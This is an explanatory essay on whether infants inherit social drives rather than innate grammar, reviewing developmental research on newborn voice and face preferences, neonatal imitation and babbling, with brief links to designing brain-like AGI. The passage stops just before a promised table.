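# Innate Social Motivation and Language Learning: Whether Infants Inherit Drives Rather Than Grammar, and What Follows for Brain-Like AGI

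## What could a child inherit for learning language?

Innate social motivation is an inborn tendency to seek out other people, attend to them, and find their attention and responses rewarding. Most theories of how children learn to talk give it some role, and a few give it the main one. In those theories, an infant inherits little knowledge of language itself, but has drives to listen to voices, babble, share attention, imitate, and get a response, which keep putting it in situations where people learn languages. The better-known view is that children inherit part of grammar itself. Psychologists and linguists have argued over this for decades, and the question has recently come up in AI safety too, because anyone who wants to build a machine that learns as a brain does has to decide what to build in from the start.

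### The puzzle and the nativist answer

Children learn a full grammar in about three years, without much instruction. Most linguists think that adults correct children's sentences too rarely for children to rely on correction. Adults also don't have to tailor their speech to the learner. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Innateness and Language*, Dupre cites fieldwork among Kaluli speakers in Papua New Guinea, who do not treat infants as partners in conversation because they believe that infants understand nothing. Kaluli children still learn the language with no sign of delay.

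Children somehow come to reject certain sentences they have never heard. A child learning English hears *Anna will paint the door* and *What will Anna paint?*, and could work out a rule for turning the first into the second. Applying that rule to *Anna will paint the door and the fence*, to ask only about the fence, gives *What will Anna paint the door and?*, which English speakers reject. They have never heard that sentence, but they have also never heard most of the good sentences they accept, so its absence alone does not explain why they reject it. The linguist John Ross described this restriction in 1967, and according to Dupre, such constraints appear in every language that linguists have examined.

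Noam Chomsky built his argument from the poverty of the stimulus on cases like this one. In outline, and simplifying Dupre's reconstruction a little, it runs:

1. Adult speakers know some particular fact about their language (say, that the question about the fence is bad).
2. As children they heard a certain body of speech, in certain situations.
3. They had general-purpose ways of learning, such as noticing patterns and keeping statistics.
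4. Those ways of learning, applied to that speech, would not have led them to the fact in question.
5. So they brought something else to the task, and that something was innate.
6. What they brought serves language and nothing else.

The first four steps are premises, and the fifth follows from them. The sixth needs separate support, since an inheritance that helps with language might also help with other things. Readers often infer the sixth from the fifth without noticing this gap. It matters here because a drive to attend to people is innate but is not part of grammar.

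Chomsky and his followers do take the sixth step, concluding that children are born with a Universal Grammar, a set of constraints on what a human language can be. Steven Pinker reached a similar conclusion from the regular endings in English words like *kissed* and *dogs*. *Rethinking Innateness* (Elman et al., 1996) quotes him as finding there a system with principles "that could not have been learned", possibly with its own genetic basis, though he did not believe in a single gene for grammar. The argument has been enormously influential. The philosophers Ramsey and Stich report that Jerry Fodor called it "the existence proof for the possibility of cognitive science".

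Nativists disagree about what a child inherits, and their proposals have shrunk over the decades. From the 1980s, Chomsky's school pictured a child born with universal principles and a set of switches. One switch determines whether the verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese, and a child would need only a handful of sentences to set it. But evolution would have had to supply all these principles and switches, and language is a young trait by biological standards. Partly for that reason, Chomsky's later Minimalist Program tries to reduce the language-specific part to one operation, Merge, which joins two expressions into a larger one. Rejecting innate grammar therefore means rejecting much more under the earlier theory than under the later one.

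In a related mathematical argument, E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that, for certain classes of grammar, a learner who gets only correct sentences and is never told which sentences are wrong cannot find the right grammar. Elman and colleagues reply that the proof assumes a child who treats grammar as discrete rules over discrete symbols, considers one whole grammar at a time, and accepts or rejects it on each new sentence. Children probably don't learn this way. The reply seems right, and it means that Gold's proof doesn't show that grammar is unlearnable for children. Whether they learn it unaided from the speech they actually get remains an open question.

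### What else a genome could supply

Grammar is only one of the things a child might inherit for learning language. Elman and colleagues, who studied child development and simulated neural networks, sorted the possibilities into three levels. The most specific is *representations*, meaning finished pieces of knowledge, which in a brain would have to be particular fine-grained patterns of connection between neurons in the cortex. The second is *architecture*, which covers the types of neuron in a region, how its layers connect, and how regions connect to one another and to the eyes, ears and mouth. The third is *timing*, the schedule on which parts of the brain mature. Small changes in this schedule can greatly affect what an animal can eventually do.

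They then argue that the first level is nearly always empty. Research on vertebrate brain development had convinced them that genes do not specify the cortex synapse by synapse, so they conclude that innate knowledge of grammar is "rarely, if ever" a tenable idea. They suspected this would be the book's most controversial claim. But the argument works only if innate grammar must take the form of prewired synapses, and a nativist can reject that premise. Dupre notes that most recent nativists talk of constraints on how a language system can develop, and such constraints need not be stored as statements.

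This scheme has no separate level for two other kinds of inheritance. One is the *learning bias*, a built-in tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. When a young child hears a new word in the presence of a new animal, the child takes the word to name the whole animal, although the evidence so far would also fit its colour or its tail. Such a bias can exist without any knowledge. Engineers wire convolutional networks, the standard image-recognition programs of the 2010s, to look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, so an untrained network has this bias before it can recognise anything.

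Biases may not have to be strong, either. *What enables human language?* (Arnon, Carmel and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Science*, discusses simulations in which each generation of learners picks up its language from the previous one. The effect of a slight preference in each learner accumulates over the generations until the population's language looks as though a rigid constraint had shaped it. If real languages have evolved like that, a feature found in every language is poor evidence that each child inherits a strict rule for it.

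The remaining kind of inheritance is the *drive*. Drives and rewards determine what a learner seeks, attends to and repeats. *Rethinking Innateness* comes close to this idea in its model of how chicks become attached to the first suitable object they see, in which a crude system below the cortex steers a learning system in the cortex. But the book does not treat drives as a separate kind of inheritance.

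A person can reject innate grammar and still believe that newborns inherit a good deal. Karmiloff-Smith, Plunkett and colleagues (1998), in *What Does It Mean to Claim that Something Is ‘Innate’?*, observe that every scientist in the debate, even the most convinced empiricist, accepts that genes contribute something. These scientists disagree about how rich that contribution is and how specific it is to one domain. Even *Rethinking Innateness*, which is hostile to innate knowledge, calls the blank-slate approach doomed.

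The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same point from the engineering side in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026). A learning system that starts out useless still comes with rules for changing its connections, a wiring plan and settings such as how fast to learn. Byrnes writes that even if 50,000 patches of cortex each had a different learning algorithm, he would still say that the cortex learns from scratch.

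### A bird that can judge but not sing

Byrnes also illustrates an inherited drive with a hypothetical bird. It hatches with a brainstem circuit that tells good song from bad, but no instructions for singing. The bird makes noises, and the circuit scores them. A learning system elsewhere in its brain, which at first produces nothing useful, keeps what scored well and varies it. After enough attempts, the bird sings properly. If others of its kind hatch with the same circuit, they will arrive at much the same song. A naturalist would rightly call that song innate, even though no bird inherited instructions for producing it.

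That is motivational innateness, in which the genes supply a standard or a reward and the animal learns whatever satisfies it. With representational innateness, a bird would hatch with the song already in its motor system. An observer might find it hard to tell the two birds apart once they are grown.

Byrnes says he invented the bird, though he had in mind some real findings about reward-like signals in songbird brains. As far as he knows, researchers have not settled how a real bird acquires its standard. It might inherit a template or form one by listening to adults.

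A circuit that can distinguish good song from bad must contain some information about song, so the bird does inherit knowledge, in the circuit that evaluates song rather than the one that produces it. If the evaluating circuit is detailed enough, it could contain as much knowledge as any innate grammar. Whether a theory of drives is more economical than a theory of innate knowledge therefore depends on how simple that circuit can be and still guide learning.

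Another difference between human infants and the bird is that the bird can inherit its standard, because its species has one kind of song. No infant can be born with a detector for good Kaluli, since the same infant would have learned Japanese if it had grown up in Osaka. A child's standard for a particular language has to come from outside, either from remembered speech that it tries to match or from the people who answer it. The child could instead inherit the wish to match and the wish to be answered.

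### The hypothesis in two strengths

Several researchers have based accounts of language learning on such wishes, or on closely related social abilities, but their claims differ. In *The Child's Path to Spoken Language* (1993), the psycholinguist John Locke argued that infants study faces and voices for social reasons and begin to learn speech by doing so. His account still includes a separate mechanism for grammatical analysis, which becomes active later. Syal and Finlay (2011) looked for the decisive human change outside the cortex, in circuits that link social reward to vocal learning.

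Kuhl, in *Language and the Social Brain*, proposes that social interaction "gates" the learning of speech. She places the idea between Chomsky's innate grammar and B. F. Skinner's view that parents shape speech by rewarding it. She suggests that a live partner might help by raising the infant's motivation and by giving it information, for instance through the direction of the partner's gaze. She writes that she does not yet fully understand how the gating works, or whether gating is the right idea.

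Michael Tomasello goes furthest in explaining language learning without innate grammar, but he still has children inheriting more than motives. As Dupre summarises his position, they have innate systems for finding patterns, reading minds, attending, coordinating and collaborating. Levinson (2025), in *The Origin of the Interaction Engine and Its Role in Language Evolution*, describes a related package of turn-taking, precise timing, reading intentions and assuming cooperation. He thinks this package came before language in evolution and that each child still uses it to get started on a first language. Levinson concedes that its marks on the structure of languages are not so obvious, though one would expect them to be clear.

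The social-motivation hypothesis has a strong form and a weak form, which this literature often conflates. In the strong form, drives replace innate grammar, and an infant with the right social motives and a good general-purpose learning system will learn grammar from experience. In the weak form, children need both drives and learning biases, some of which may be specific to language. Locke fits the weak form, and so do Arnon and colleagues, who treat social motivation as one of several ingredients, along with biological preparedness and cultural transmission. Tomasello comes nearest to the strong form, but he doesn't hold it in its pure form because he also posits innate mind-reading and pattern-finding. Chomsky could accept the weak form without giving up any of his central claims.

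Arnon and colleagues report a comparison that shows why the difference matters. Experimenters rewarded macaque monkeys for correctly producing sequences with a nested, tree-like structure, similar to the kind linguists find in sentences. The monkeys needed many months and tens of thousands of rewarded trials to learn them, while preschool children learned the same systems in as few as six trials. Reward alone taught the monkeys this kind of structure very slowly, and the children seem to have had a bias that the monkeys lacked. The comparison does not show that the bias is innate, though, because the preschoolers already spoke a language full of nested structure, which may explain some of their speed.

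Pearl (2021) describes the stimulus argument as essentially a claim about the data available to children. Drives could matter to this argument because they affect which data a child gets: whose speech it listens to, how closely, and how much conversation it provokes. Dupre argues that critics of nativism must show not only that the evidence for a rule exists somewhere in the child's surroundings, but also that the child can attend to it and process it reliably. A drive could help explain why the child attends to the evidence, but it cannot supply evidence that is entirely missing. Nativists say the evidence is missing for the bad question about the fence and for the rules that depend on a sentence's structure rather than on the order of its words.

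Experiments showing that infants learn better with people around therefore support the weak form, but they do not favour the strong form over Chomsky's view, because an innate grammar would also need attention and input.

### Three jobs for a social drive

The claim that social motivation helps is too vague to test, because a social drive could help a child learn to talk in three different ways, and an experiment may provide evidence about only one of them.

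The first job is *selecting input*. A child who prefers voices to other sounds and faces to other objects spends more time attending to the parts of the world that carry language. It can narrow its input further by following a speaker's eyes to the object under discussion. These tendencies change the data the child learns from without giving it any knowledge of grammar or vocabulary.

A drive can also *prompt practice* by getting the child to vocalise at all. Arnon and colleagues describe babbling as self-rewarding, something infants do without an immediate trigger or external reward. The reward is endogenous, meaning that the learner's own behaviour generates it. They suggest that this self-rewarding stage provides the raw material for later learning under the influence of other people. In older speakers, the same drive may take the form of the unusually strong human urge to tell each other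 things for its own sake.

The remaining job is *grading output*, which means repeating what gets a good response. Byrnes's bird judges its own output. A child might do the same, if making a sound that matches a remembered one is pleasant, or it might depend on social reward, a smile or reply from another person. Social reward works only if it is contingent, meaning it promptly follows what the infant did and depends on it, so a mother's random smiles would not help the infant learn which sounds to repeat.

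Of the three, only grading could in principle show a child that it has said something wrong, so it bears most directly on the missing corrections in the stimulus argument. But it seems poorly suited to teaching grammar, because a response usually arrives for a whole utterance without identifying the faulty part, and adults mostly respond to what a child means. For example, a parent who hands over the cup after *want juice me* rewards an ungrammatical sentence.

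Many experiments combine these jobs. A live tutor holds an infant's attention, may prompt it to vocalise, and answers when it does, so a difference in results between live and recorded speech could come from any of the three. To find out which, an experimenter has to hold some of them fixed, for instance by keeping the amount of attention the same and changing only the timing of the answers, or by counting how much infants babble when nobody answers.

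## What do newborns prefer, and how little knowledge does that take?

A drive toward people needs a detector, some part of the brain that responds differently to voices than to slamming doors, just as Byrnes's hypothetical bird needs a circuit that judges song. So the social-motivation hypothesis must include some inherited representations as well as drives.

The inherited detector could still be crude and contain nothing about grammar. A circuit that picks out voices holds no information about whether verbs come before or after their objects. Psychologists can estimate how crude the detector is by playing newborns other sounds. If a day-old baby responds to one of these sounds just as it responds to speech, its detector probably can't tell the two apart.

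### Speech, synthetic speech and monkey calls

The psychologists Athena Vouloumanos and Janet Werker compared newborns' interest in two sounds by measuring how they sucked on a pacifier. According to the science programme Science Update, one was a spoken nonsense word, *lif*, and the other was a computer-generated sound with the melody and main frequencies of speech. Over the session, the babies sucked more and more for the speech and less and less for the imitation.

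In experiments like these, a baby's sucking turns the sound on, so a baby who sucks harder is working to hear it. This effort is better evidence of a drive than looking or listening alone, because it suggests that the sound is rewarding as well as noticeable.

Newborns' preference for speech turned out to be less specific than it seemed. In *The Tuning of Human Neonates' Preference for Speech*, Vouloumanos, Hauser and colleagues (2010) played nonsense speech and rhesus monkey calls to 30 newborns and 16 three-month-olds. The newborns showed no preference between the two, while the three-month-olds preferred speech. Vouloumanos told Live Science (*Monkey's Voice Good as Human's for Newborn Babies*) that she kept testing more babies because she couldn't believe the result. Adding participants until the expected result appears makes false positives more likely, but that is little concern here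 because the expected result never appeared. Still, 30 babies are too few to rule out a slight preference for speech.

Other work supports a broad detector. Cristia, Minagawa and Dupoux (2014), in *Responses to Vocalizations and Auditory Controls in the Human Newborn Brain*, used near-infrared light to record how the brains of 40 newborns responded to speech, emotional sounds made by humans and macaques, and distorted control sounds. The newborns' brains responded to sound, but without clear selectivity for any one kind. A 2024 review, *Developmental origins of natural sound perception*, describes a similar pattern across many studies. Babies prefer biological sounds to artificial ones from birth, but most of these studies found no special treatment of speech over primate calls until three or four months. The reviewers point out that speech and primate calls share acoustic properties such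 as harmonic structure, in which the frequencies are multiples of one base frequency.

*Neural specialization for speech in the first months of life* reports that by three months, infants prefer speech even to other human noises such as laughter and coughing. Experience, maturation or both must narrow the preference between birth and three months. Until then, a detector that cannot tell a person's voice from a monkey's will work well in most homes, because the baby never hears a monkey.

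### What a foetus might already have learned

A foetus begins to hear about three months before birth, and the voice it hears most is its mother's. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer found that newborns changed how they sucked to switch on a recording of their own mother reading a nursery rhyme, although they had spent at most 12 hours with her since birth. The usual interpretation, described in *Mothers say “baby” and their newborns do not choose to listen*, is that the babies remembered her voice from the womb. Genes could hardly specify one particular woman's voice. And if a foetus can learn to like its mother's voice, it might also learn to like speech in general.

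Vouloumanos disagreed, at least in part. In *When do babies develop a love of speech?* (2006), a press report on her work, she claimed to have shown "an experience-independent component" in the preference. The design gives her some support, because the synthetic sound copied the melody of speech, which is among the features most likely to reach a fetus through the mother's body. If babies had only come to like the muffled melodies they heard in the womb, they should have liked both sounds about equally.

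The monkey calls are harder to interpret. No foetus has heard a rhesus monkey, so if newborns had learned in the womb to like speech in particular, they should have preferred it to the calls. But they might have learned to like something broader, such as any harmonic sound that rises and falls, which would include monkey calls. Researchers can't test this by keeping a human foetus in silence. An innate component seems likely, but these experiments don't prove one.

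If exposure to speech in the womb fully explained why newborns prefer voices, the hypothesis would still partly hold. Infants would inherit only a tendency to like familiar sounds, and hearing speech before birth would turn it into a liking for voices. The genome would need to supply even less knowledge, but the inherited drive would no longer be specifically social.

### Three black squares

Faces avoid most of this difficulty, since a foetus cannot see any. Newborns prefer faces within an hour of birth, according to the 2024 review *Face processing in animal models*, and they also prefer three black squares arranged as an upside-down triangle. The features that attract them seem to be an oval outline, more detail in the upper half than the lower, and the right pattern of light and dark, all of which a drawing can have without eyes, a nose or an expression.

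Mark Johnson, who co-wrote *Rethinking Innateness*, had earlier proposed with John Morton that infants process faces using two mechanisms, which *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes. The first, Conspec, lies below the cortex and turns the baby toward anything with the rough geometry of a face. This gives the second, Conlern, the experience it needs. Conlern is in the cortex and has to learn to recognise faces. The evidence that the first mechanism is subcortical is mostly indirect. *Fast Detector/First Responder* explains that the cortex is immature at birth, so older structures probably control where a newborn looks.

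Some researchers doubt that the bias is specific to faces. Newborns also prefer top-heavy patterns that are not faces, and a general quirk of the visual system could produce both preferences. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that by three months the preference for top-heavy patterns has gone and only the preference for faces remains. Whatever the cause of the bias, its effect on learning is much the same, because the top-heavy shape that most often appears over a cot is a face.

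The bias may also be very old. *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, which compares human newborns with newly hatched chicks, proposes that many vertebrates share it. If they do, the bias alone cannot explain why only humans talk. It could still help human babies use whatever else they have inherited.

The preference is not strong either, at least in the most recent large test. In *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth*, Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues (2026) showed 130 babies, on average 33 hours old, a silent 70-second video with a woman's moving, smiling face on one side and a row of swinging pendulum balls on the other. The babies spent 54.75% of their looking time on the face, a small effect (d = 0.26, meaning the average was about a quarter of a standard deviation above an even split). Girls averaged 58.5% and boys 51.2%, and the boys' looking times for the two sides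 did not differ reliably.

Khan and colleagues concede that the face and the pendulum differed in colour, contrast and kind of motion, so the babies may not have been responding to anything social. Each baby also had only one successful trial. But boys do learn to talk, so either a minute of video is a poor measure of the drive, or a child can learn to talk without much of a face preference on its first day.

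### The voice adults use with babies

Newborns also seem to care about tone of voice. In *First Sounds of Emotion*, a 2026 study, they sucked more when they heard happy sentences than neutral or sad ones. Adults in many cultures speak to babies in a high, melodic voice, and infants' preference for this child-directed speech is one of the best-known findings in developmental psychology.

ManyBabies, a collaboration that runs the same infant experiment in many places, also put the preference for child-directed speech to an unusually demanding test in 67 laboratories. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* reports that infants overall preferred child-directed speech to speech between adults. Results varied widely between laboratories, from strong preferences to none, and a handful found that infants preferred speech between adults. *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference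 Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication* (Zettersten, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compared the project's data with earlier published studies and found that the two agreed.

The average preference therefore looks real, but the project did not test newborns. Its infants were old enough to have learned that this voice tends to come with food and company, so the result is weak evidence about what they inherited. Children can also learn language without hearing much speech of this kind, as Kaluli children do.

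### Do newborns imitate?

Imitation would take much more inherited knowledge than any of these preferences. To copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, a newborn has to match a movement it sees to one it can only feel, because it has never seen its own face. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants a few weeks old copied tongue protrusion and other face and hand gestures. Many researchers concluded that humans are born with a system that links other people's actions to their own.

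Later experiments often failed to find the effect. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* reports Moshe Anisfeld's count of 76 tests of particular gestures from 26 experiments. Newborns significantly matched tongue protrusion in 12 of 23 tests, mouth opening in 3 of 16, and all other gestures in 13 of 37.

Newborns' tongue protrusion may have a simpler explanation than imitation. Babies may stick out their tongues when something excites them, or when they want to explore it with their mouths, and a face with a moving tongue is exciting to see. The baby's response would then resemble the adult's by coincidence. *Testing the arousal hypothesis of neonatal imitation in infant rhesus macaques* notes that tongue protrusion is the gesture newborns match most consistently, and perhaps the only one, which makes this explanation hard to dismiss. Testing a second gesture would help, because a baby that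 imitates should stick out its tongue more for a tongue and open its mouth more for an open mouth.

Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, ran the largest longitudinal test of newborn imitation. They showed 106 infants a range of gestures at four ages between one and nine weeks. The infants were as likely to produce a non-matching action as a matching one.

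Meltzoff and 12 colleagues replied in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listing 11 flaws in the design, including a long procedure that they thought would tire newborns. They also reanalysed the raw data and found that infants matched tongue protrusion at all four ages. In *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020), Oostenbroek's group called that analysis statistically liberal and post hoc. They also found that a newborn's apparent imitation did not predict its later social behaviour. Even if the reanalysis is right, it shows matching only for tongue protrusion, which excitement could explain.

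In the main meta-analysis, *Does neonatal imitation exist?* (2021), Davis, Redshaw and colleagues combined 336 results from 26 papers. On average, newborns produced a gesture more often after seeing it, and the effect was fairly large (d = 0.68), but the results varied widely. Davis and colleagues tested 13 features of method that earlier reviewers had suggested as reasons why some studies found no imitation, such as who showed the gesture and how the baby was held. None of them explained the variation, but the research group did. Six of the 16 groups consistently found imitation, and the others didn't. The least precise studies also tended to report the largest effects, as one would expect if small studies that found nothing went unpublished.

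Davis and colleagues suggest that either some laboratories are doing something important that nobody has identified, or newborns do not imitate at all. All seven had worked on the 2016 study, so they are not neutral. But the pattern in the data is a problem for any theory built on newborn imitation, and they are surely right that a foundation for all later social learning should be easier to find.

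Newer studies have not settled whether newborns imitate. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues, in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* (2019), reported that 42 newborns imitated finger gestures and a head tilt as well as tongue protrusion. Davis and colleagues object that the experimenters had no fixed rule for when to stop demonstrating and might unconsciously have stopped just after a match. In 2026, Simsir, Engur and Yılmaz tested 50 newborns, using scorers who did not know which gesture each baby had seen. The babies matched tongue protrusion but not mouth opening, as the excitement account would again predict. *The development of play face mimicry* (2026) reports that infants reliably copy happy expressions at about seven months, or five months if they can hear the expression as well as see it.

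Given this evidence, we shouldn't assume that newborns can already imitate. They might still inherit a drive to match other people, which would become useful once they had learned which of their own movements look or sound like other people's. Such a drive would require much less prewiring than an innate ability to imitate, and the absence of imitation at birth is not evidence against it.

### How a crude cue can teach a rich category

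A newborn that starts with a preference for three dark blobs must still learn to understand faces, hands and glances. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (2012), built a computer model that also starts with simple biases and learns to find human hands in video without anyone labelling them. Hands are hard to learn about just by watching, because they change shape constantly and are seldom the most striking thing in view.

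The model's main built-in hint is the "mover" event, in which something moving reaches a stationary thing and leaves it changed. It learns in four steps:

1. The program divides each frame into small cells. It looks for a cell that stays still for two seconds, has motion flow in and out within about a second, and then settles down looking different. A hand taking a cup from a table produces this sequence in the cell where the cup stood.
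2. It cuts out the picture around each such event and treats it as a probable hand. It then trains a standard image classifier to tell 2,500 of these pictures from nearby background. Only about 65% of them really show hands.
3. The resulting classifier is cautious. When it reports a hand it is right 97% of the time, but it finds just 2% of the hands in the video, mostly those grasping something.
4. The program tracks the hands it has found for up to two seconds, which adds new shapes. It also learns where hands usually are in relation to the face and arms. A familiar position helps it recognise an unfamiliar shape, and the reverse. After three rounds it performs nearly as well as the same program trained on hands that people had labelled.

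All of this took about 65 minutes of video. Other hints worked much worse. When Ullman and colleagues had the program collect whatever moved most, only 16.8% of the pictures contained hands. With general-purpose methods for finding striking or informative regions, fewer than 2% did. The program also did not learn to recognise other people's hands on objects from footage of a person's own hands, filmed from near the head. A learner with no hint or a very general one would probably have missed hands altogether.

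The hint was wrong about a third of the time and still worked, presumably because hands look somewhat alike and the mistakes have little in common. A voice detector that also responds to monkey calls could succeed for a similar reason.

The model then uses the same events to learn to tell where people are looking. People tend to look at an object just before they touch it, so whenever the model detects a mover event, it finds the person's face and stores the direction from the face to the point of contact as the direction of gaze. To estimate where a new face is looking, it averages the directions it stored for the ten most similar faces. It was nearly as accurate as adults judging the same pictures. A skill like this would help a child select input.

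However, Ullman and colleagues built in more than the mover cue. The program could already track moving things and connect hands with the rest of the body. For the gaze stage, they gave it a ready-made face detector, citing evidence that infants detect faces before they follow gaze. An engineer's face detector is much better than a newborn's response to three black squares, and they did not test whether something that crude would have been enough. They also leave open whether infants inherit the mover cue or learn it early. The program also has no drives, and it receives the same video whatever it does, whereas a baby's preferences change what it sees next.

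There is some evidence that real infants learn to follow gaze in a similarly basic way. Yukie Nagai and colleagues built a robot that learned to follow gaze by simple association, and its behaviour suggested that infants would become accurate in the horizontal and vertical directions at different times. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* reports that infants showed this pattern when tested. Theories in which infants follow gaze because they understand the other person's intentions give no reason to expect this difference.

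## Why do infants babble, and what does an answer change?

A preference for voices and faces affects what a baby takes in, but it doesn't make the baby make sounds. A child who never made a sound would get no practice at speaking, and adults would have nothing to respond to. Infants make a great many sounds for most of a year before their first word.

Using all-day recordings, Long, Ramsay and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on the origin of language*, estimate that infants make an average of about 3,500 speech-like sounds a day, which far outnumber cries from the first month. Older accounts of the first two months describe mostly crying, coughing and other reflexive noises. The early speech-like sounds are coos and vowel-like murmurs, and later ones include squeals, growls and raspberries. By about seven months, according to Warlaumont (2020), infants consistently produce *canonical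 syllables*, which join a consonant and a full vowel with a quick transition, as in *ba* or *da*. These syllables matter most for language because infants can eventually use them as words.

### Babbling at nobody

*Social and endogenous infant vocalizations* (Long, Bowman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether babies direct their babbling at someone. Most people assume they do, and the researchers assumed so too, at least when parents were playing with their babies. They filmed six infants in a playroom at about 3, 6 and 10 months. The parent played with the infant in some stretches and talked to an interviewer in others. A coder then judged from gaze, timing and context whether the infant had directed each of 6,657 speech-like sounds at a person.

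The infants directed about 75% of their sounds at nobody. Even while a parent was trying to engage them, undirected sounds outnumbered directed ones by two to one, and while the parent was busy the ratio was four to one. Judging whether a sound is directed is partly intuitive, but a second coder who didn't know the hypothesis reached nearly the same figure. In a separate count, made with the sound off, the infants weren't looking at anyone during 72% of their sounds.

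Six infants is a small sample, but later home recordings covered 40 infants at three ages between 7.5 and 12 months. Coders heard solitary vocal play in 92% of 1,572 five-minute segments and any vocal turn-taking with an adult in only 20%. They agreed only modestly on how much of each a segment contained, but every group heard far more play than turn-taking.

*Preterm and full term infant vocalization and the origin of language* reports that infants alone in a room made more than three speech-like sounds a minute. They are unlikely to do this only out of habit because people have answered them in the past, even though animals often keep up a behaviour that is rewarded only occasionally. Preterm babies made at least two of these sounds a minute two months before their due date, when people had had very little time to train them.

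So infants seem to have an internal reason to vocalise, and they may not need a social drive to prompt practice. However, these studies counted sounds and did not measure whether infants enjoyed making them. Some early sounds could be by-products of breathing and arousal. The case for play is stronger later in the first year, when infants repeat one squeal for minutes or babble the same syllable at a toy.

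### What deaf infants add

According to research that Long and her colleagues review, profoundly deaf infants make the same kinds of early sounds as hearing infants, at comparable rates. They can't be copying speech or enjoying the sound of their own voices. If something rewards them, it is probably the feeling of making the sounds.

Oller and Eilers reported in 1988 that the hearing infants they followed had all begun producing canonical syllables by 10 months, while none of the deaf infants had begun before 11 months and some took much longer. The deaf infants could still get social reward from a smile or a touch, but they couldn't hear their own sounds or anyone else's. A smile probably does little to teach infants which sound to repeat if they never heard the sound that prompted it.

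Petitto and Marentette claimed in 1991 that deaf infants with deaf, signing parents babble with their hands, rhythmically repeating handshapes and movements that belong to sign language but mean nothing yet. They had compared only two deaf infants with three hearing ones. Richard Meier and Raquel Willerman later replied that hearing infants who have never seen signing make many similar movements. The evidence is thin, but if Petitto and Marentette are right, the urge to practise isn't tied to the voice, and infants apply it to whatever form of language they perceive around them.

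### Ten minutes of smiles

Company does seem to affect how infants babble. In the home recordings, canonical syllables made up about 12% of all syllables in segments with vocal play and about 19% in segments with turn-taking. These figures can't show that the adults caused the difference, since an adult may join in because the baby has started to sound like a person talking.

An experiment can separate the two. Goldstein, King and West (2003), in *Social interaction shapes babbling*, controlled when mothers reacted to their babies. Science News' *Babble Rousers* describes the procedure, which involved 30 infants averaging eight months old:

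1. For 10 minutes, each mother and baby played normally in a room full of toys.
2. For the next 10 minutes, half the mothers responded as soon as their baby vocalised, by smiling, moving closer and touching the baby. They were not allowed to speak. The other mothers did the same things when an experimenter told them to through headphones, on a schedule taken from another baby's session.
3. For the last 10 minutes, everyone played normally again.

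Babies who got contingent responses soon produced more syllables such as *da* and *gu*, and their voices became fuller and less nasal. They were still ahead of the other group in the last 10 minutes, although all the babies vocalised less by then.

The borrowed schedule makes this a good design because it gave both groups similar amounts of smiling and touching, so affection alone can't explain the difference. Imitation can't explain it either, because the mothers were silent. The remaining explanation is the timing of the mothers' responses. However, the effect only had to last 10 minutes to be detected, and the experiment didn't measure how much such responses add over a year.

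In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), Goldstein and Schwade tested how mothers' spoken replies affect babbling in infants of nine and a half months. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, some mothers answered babbling with a clear vowel and others with a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Infants who heard vowels made more vowels, and those who heard the words made more syllables with consonants and vowels. Infants whose mothers' speech wasn't timed to their babbling didn't change how they babbled.

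The infants took up the pattern of the reply and filled it with their own sounds rather than copying the words. This suggests that contingent replies also help select input, because an infant learns more from speech that arrives just after it has made a sound. It also shows one way a child could get a standard for its particular language from other people.

Infants have to learn that their sounds get answers. When an adult who has been playing with a baby suddenly goes still and silent, five-month-olds vocalise more, as if trying to restart the game, but two-month-olds don't, according to Newswise's *Babies learn power of voice through experimentation*. It also reports that babies with more responsive caregivers develop a stronger expectation that strangers will answer too.

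Infants may babble to get responses from objects as well as people. The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning* describes an experiment in which either an unfamiliar adult or a toy car responded to babies' babbling. The car rolled forward and played a vowel. When it stopped responding, the babies who had been controlling it babbled more than any other group, including those whose adult partner had stopped responding. Infants will also vocalise more to make coloured shapes appear on a screen. Perhaps they inherit a liking for anything that reacts to them. In most homes, people react to them most, so such a drive would still lead them to people.

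Evidence on longer-term effects is weaker. In a study described by the University of Iowa, mothers who paid the most attention to their infants' babbling later reported that the children used more words and gestures at 15 months. But an attentive mother may also notice more words, and a talkative baby may be easier to attend to. *The Effects of Contingent Caregiver Imitation of Infant Vocalizations* (Hirsh, Stockwell and Walker, 2014) reports an experiment in which caregivers imitated everything that three infants said. The results varied between infants.

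### The social feedback loop

Warlaumont and colleagues proposed in 2014 that these effects build on one another in ordinary life. They analysed thousands of hours of all-day recordings, which software had labelled automatically, from children with and without autism. Their proposed loop has four steps:

1. A child makes a sound, which may be speech-like or may be something else, such as a cry.
2. An adult is more likely to reply promptly if the sound was speech-like.
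3. If a speech-like sound got a reply, the child's next sound is more likely to be speech-like than if it got none.
4. The child therefore makes more speech-like sounds, which attract more replies.

*Adult responses to infant prelinguistic vocalizations are associated with infant vocabulary* describes the same two-way pattern in its review of earlier research. Warlaumont and colleagues also found a weaker form of the loop in autistic children. A smaller proportion of these children's sounds were speech-like, and adults' replies depended less on whether a sound was speech-like. The data are observational, so some of the third step could have a simpler cause. A contented child with an adult nearby is likely both to make several speech-like sounds in a row and to get replies.

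An example with invented numbers shows how such a loop could work. Suppose that 20 of an infant's first 100 sounds are speech-like and 80 are cries. Adults answer 60% of the speech-like sounds and 20% of the cries. After each round, the infant's tendency to make each kind of sound grows by half its answer rate, so by 30% for speech-like sounds and 10% for cries. After one round, the tendencies go from 20 and 80 to 26 and 88, and the speech-like share rises from 20% to 22.8%. After *n* rounds, the ratio of speech-like sounds to cries is (20/80) × (1.3/1.1)ⁿ. The table gives the speech-like share for this household and three others.

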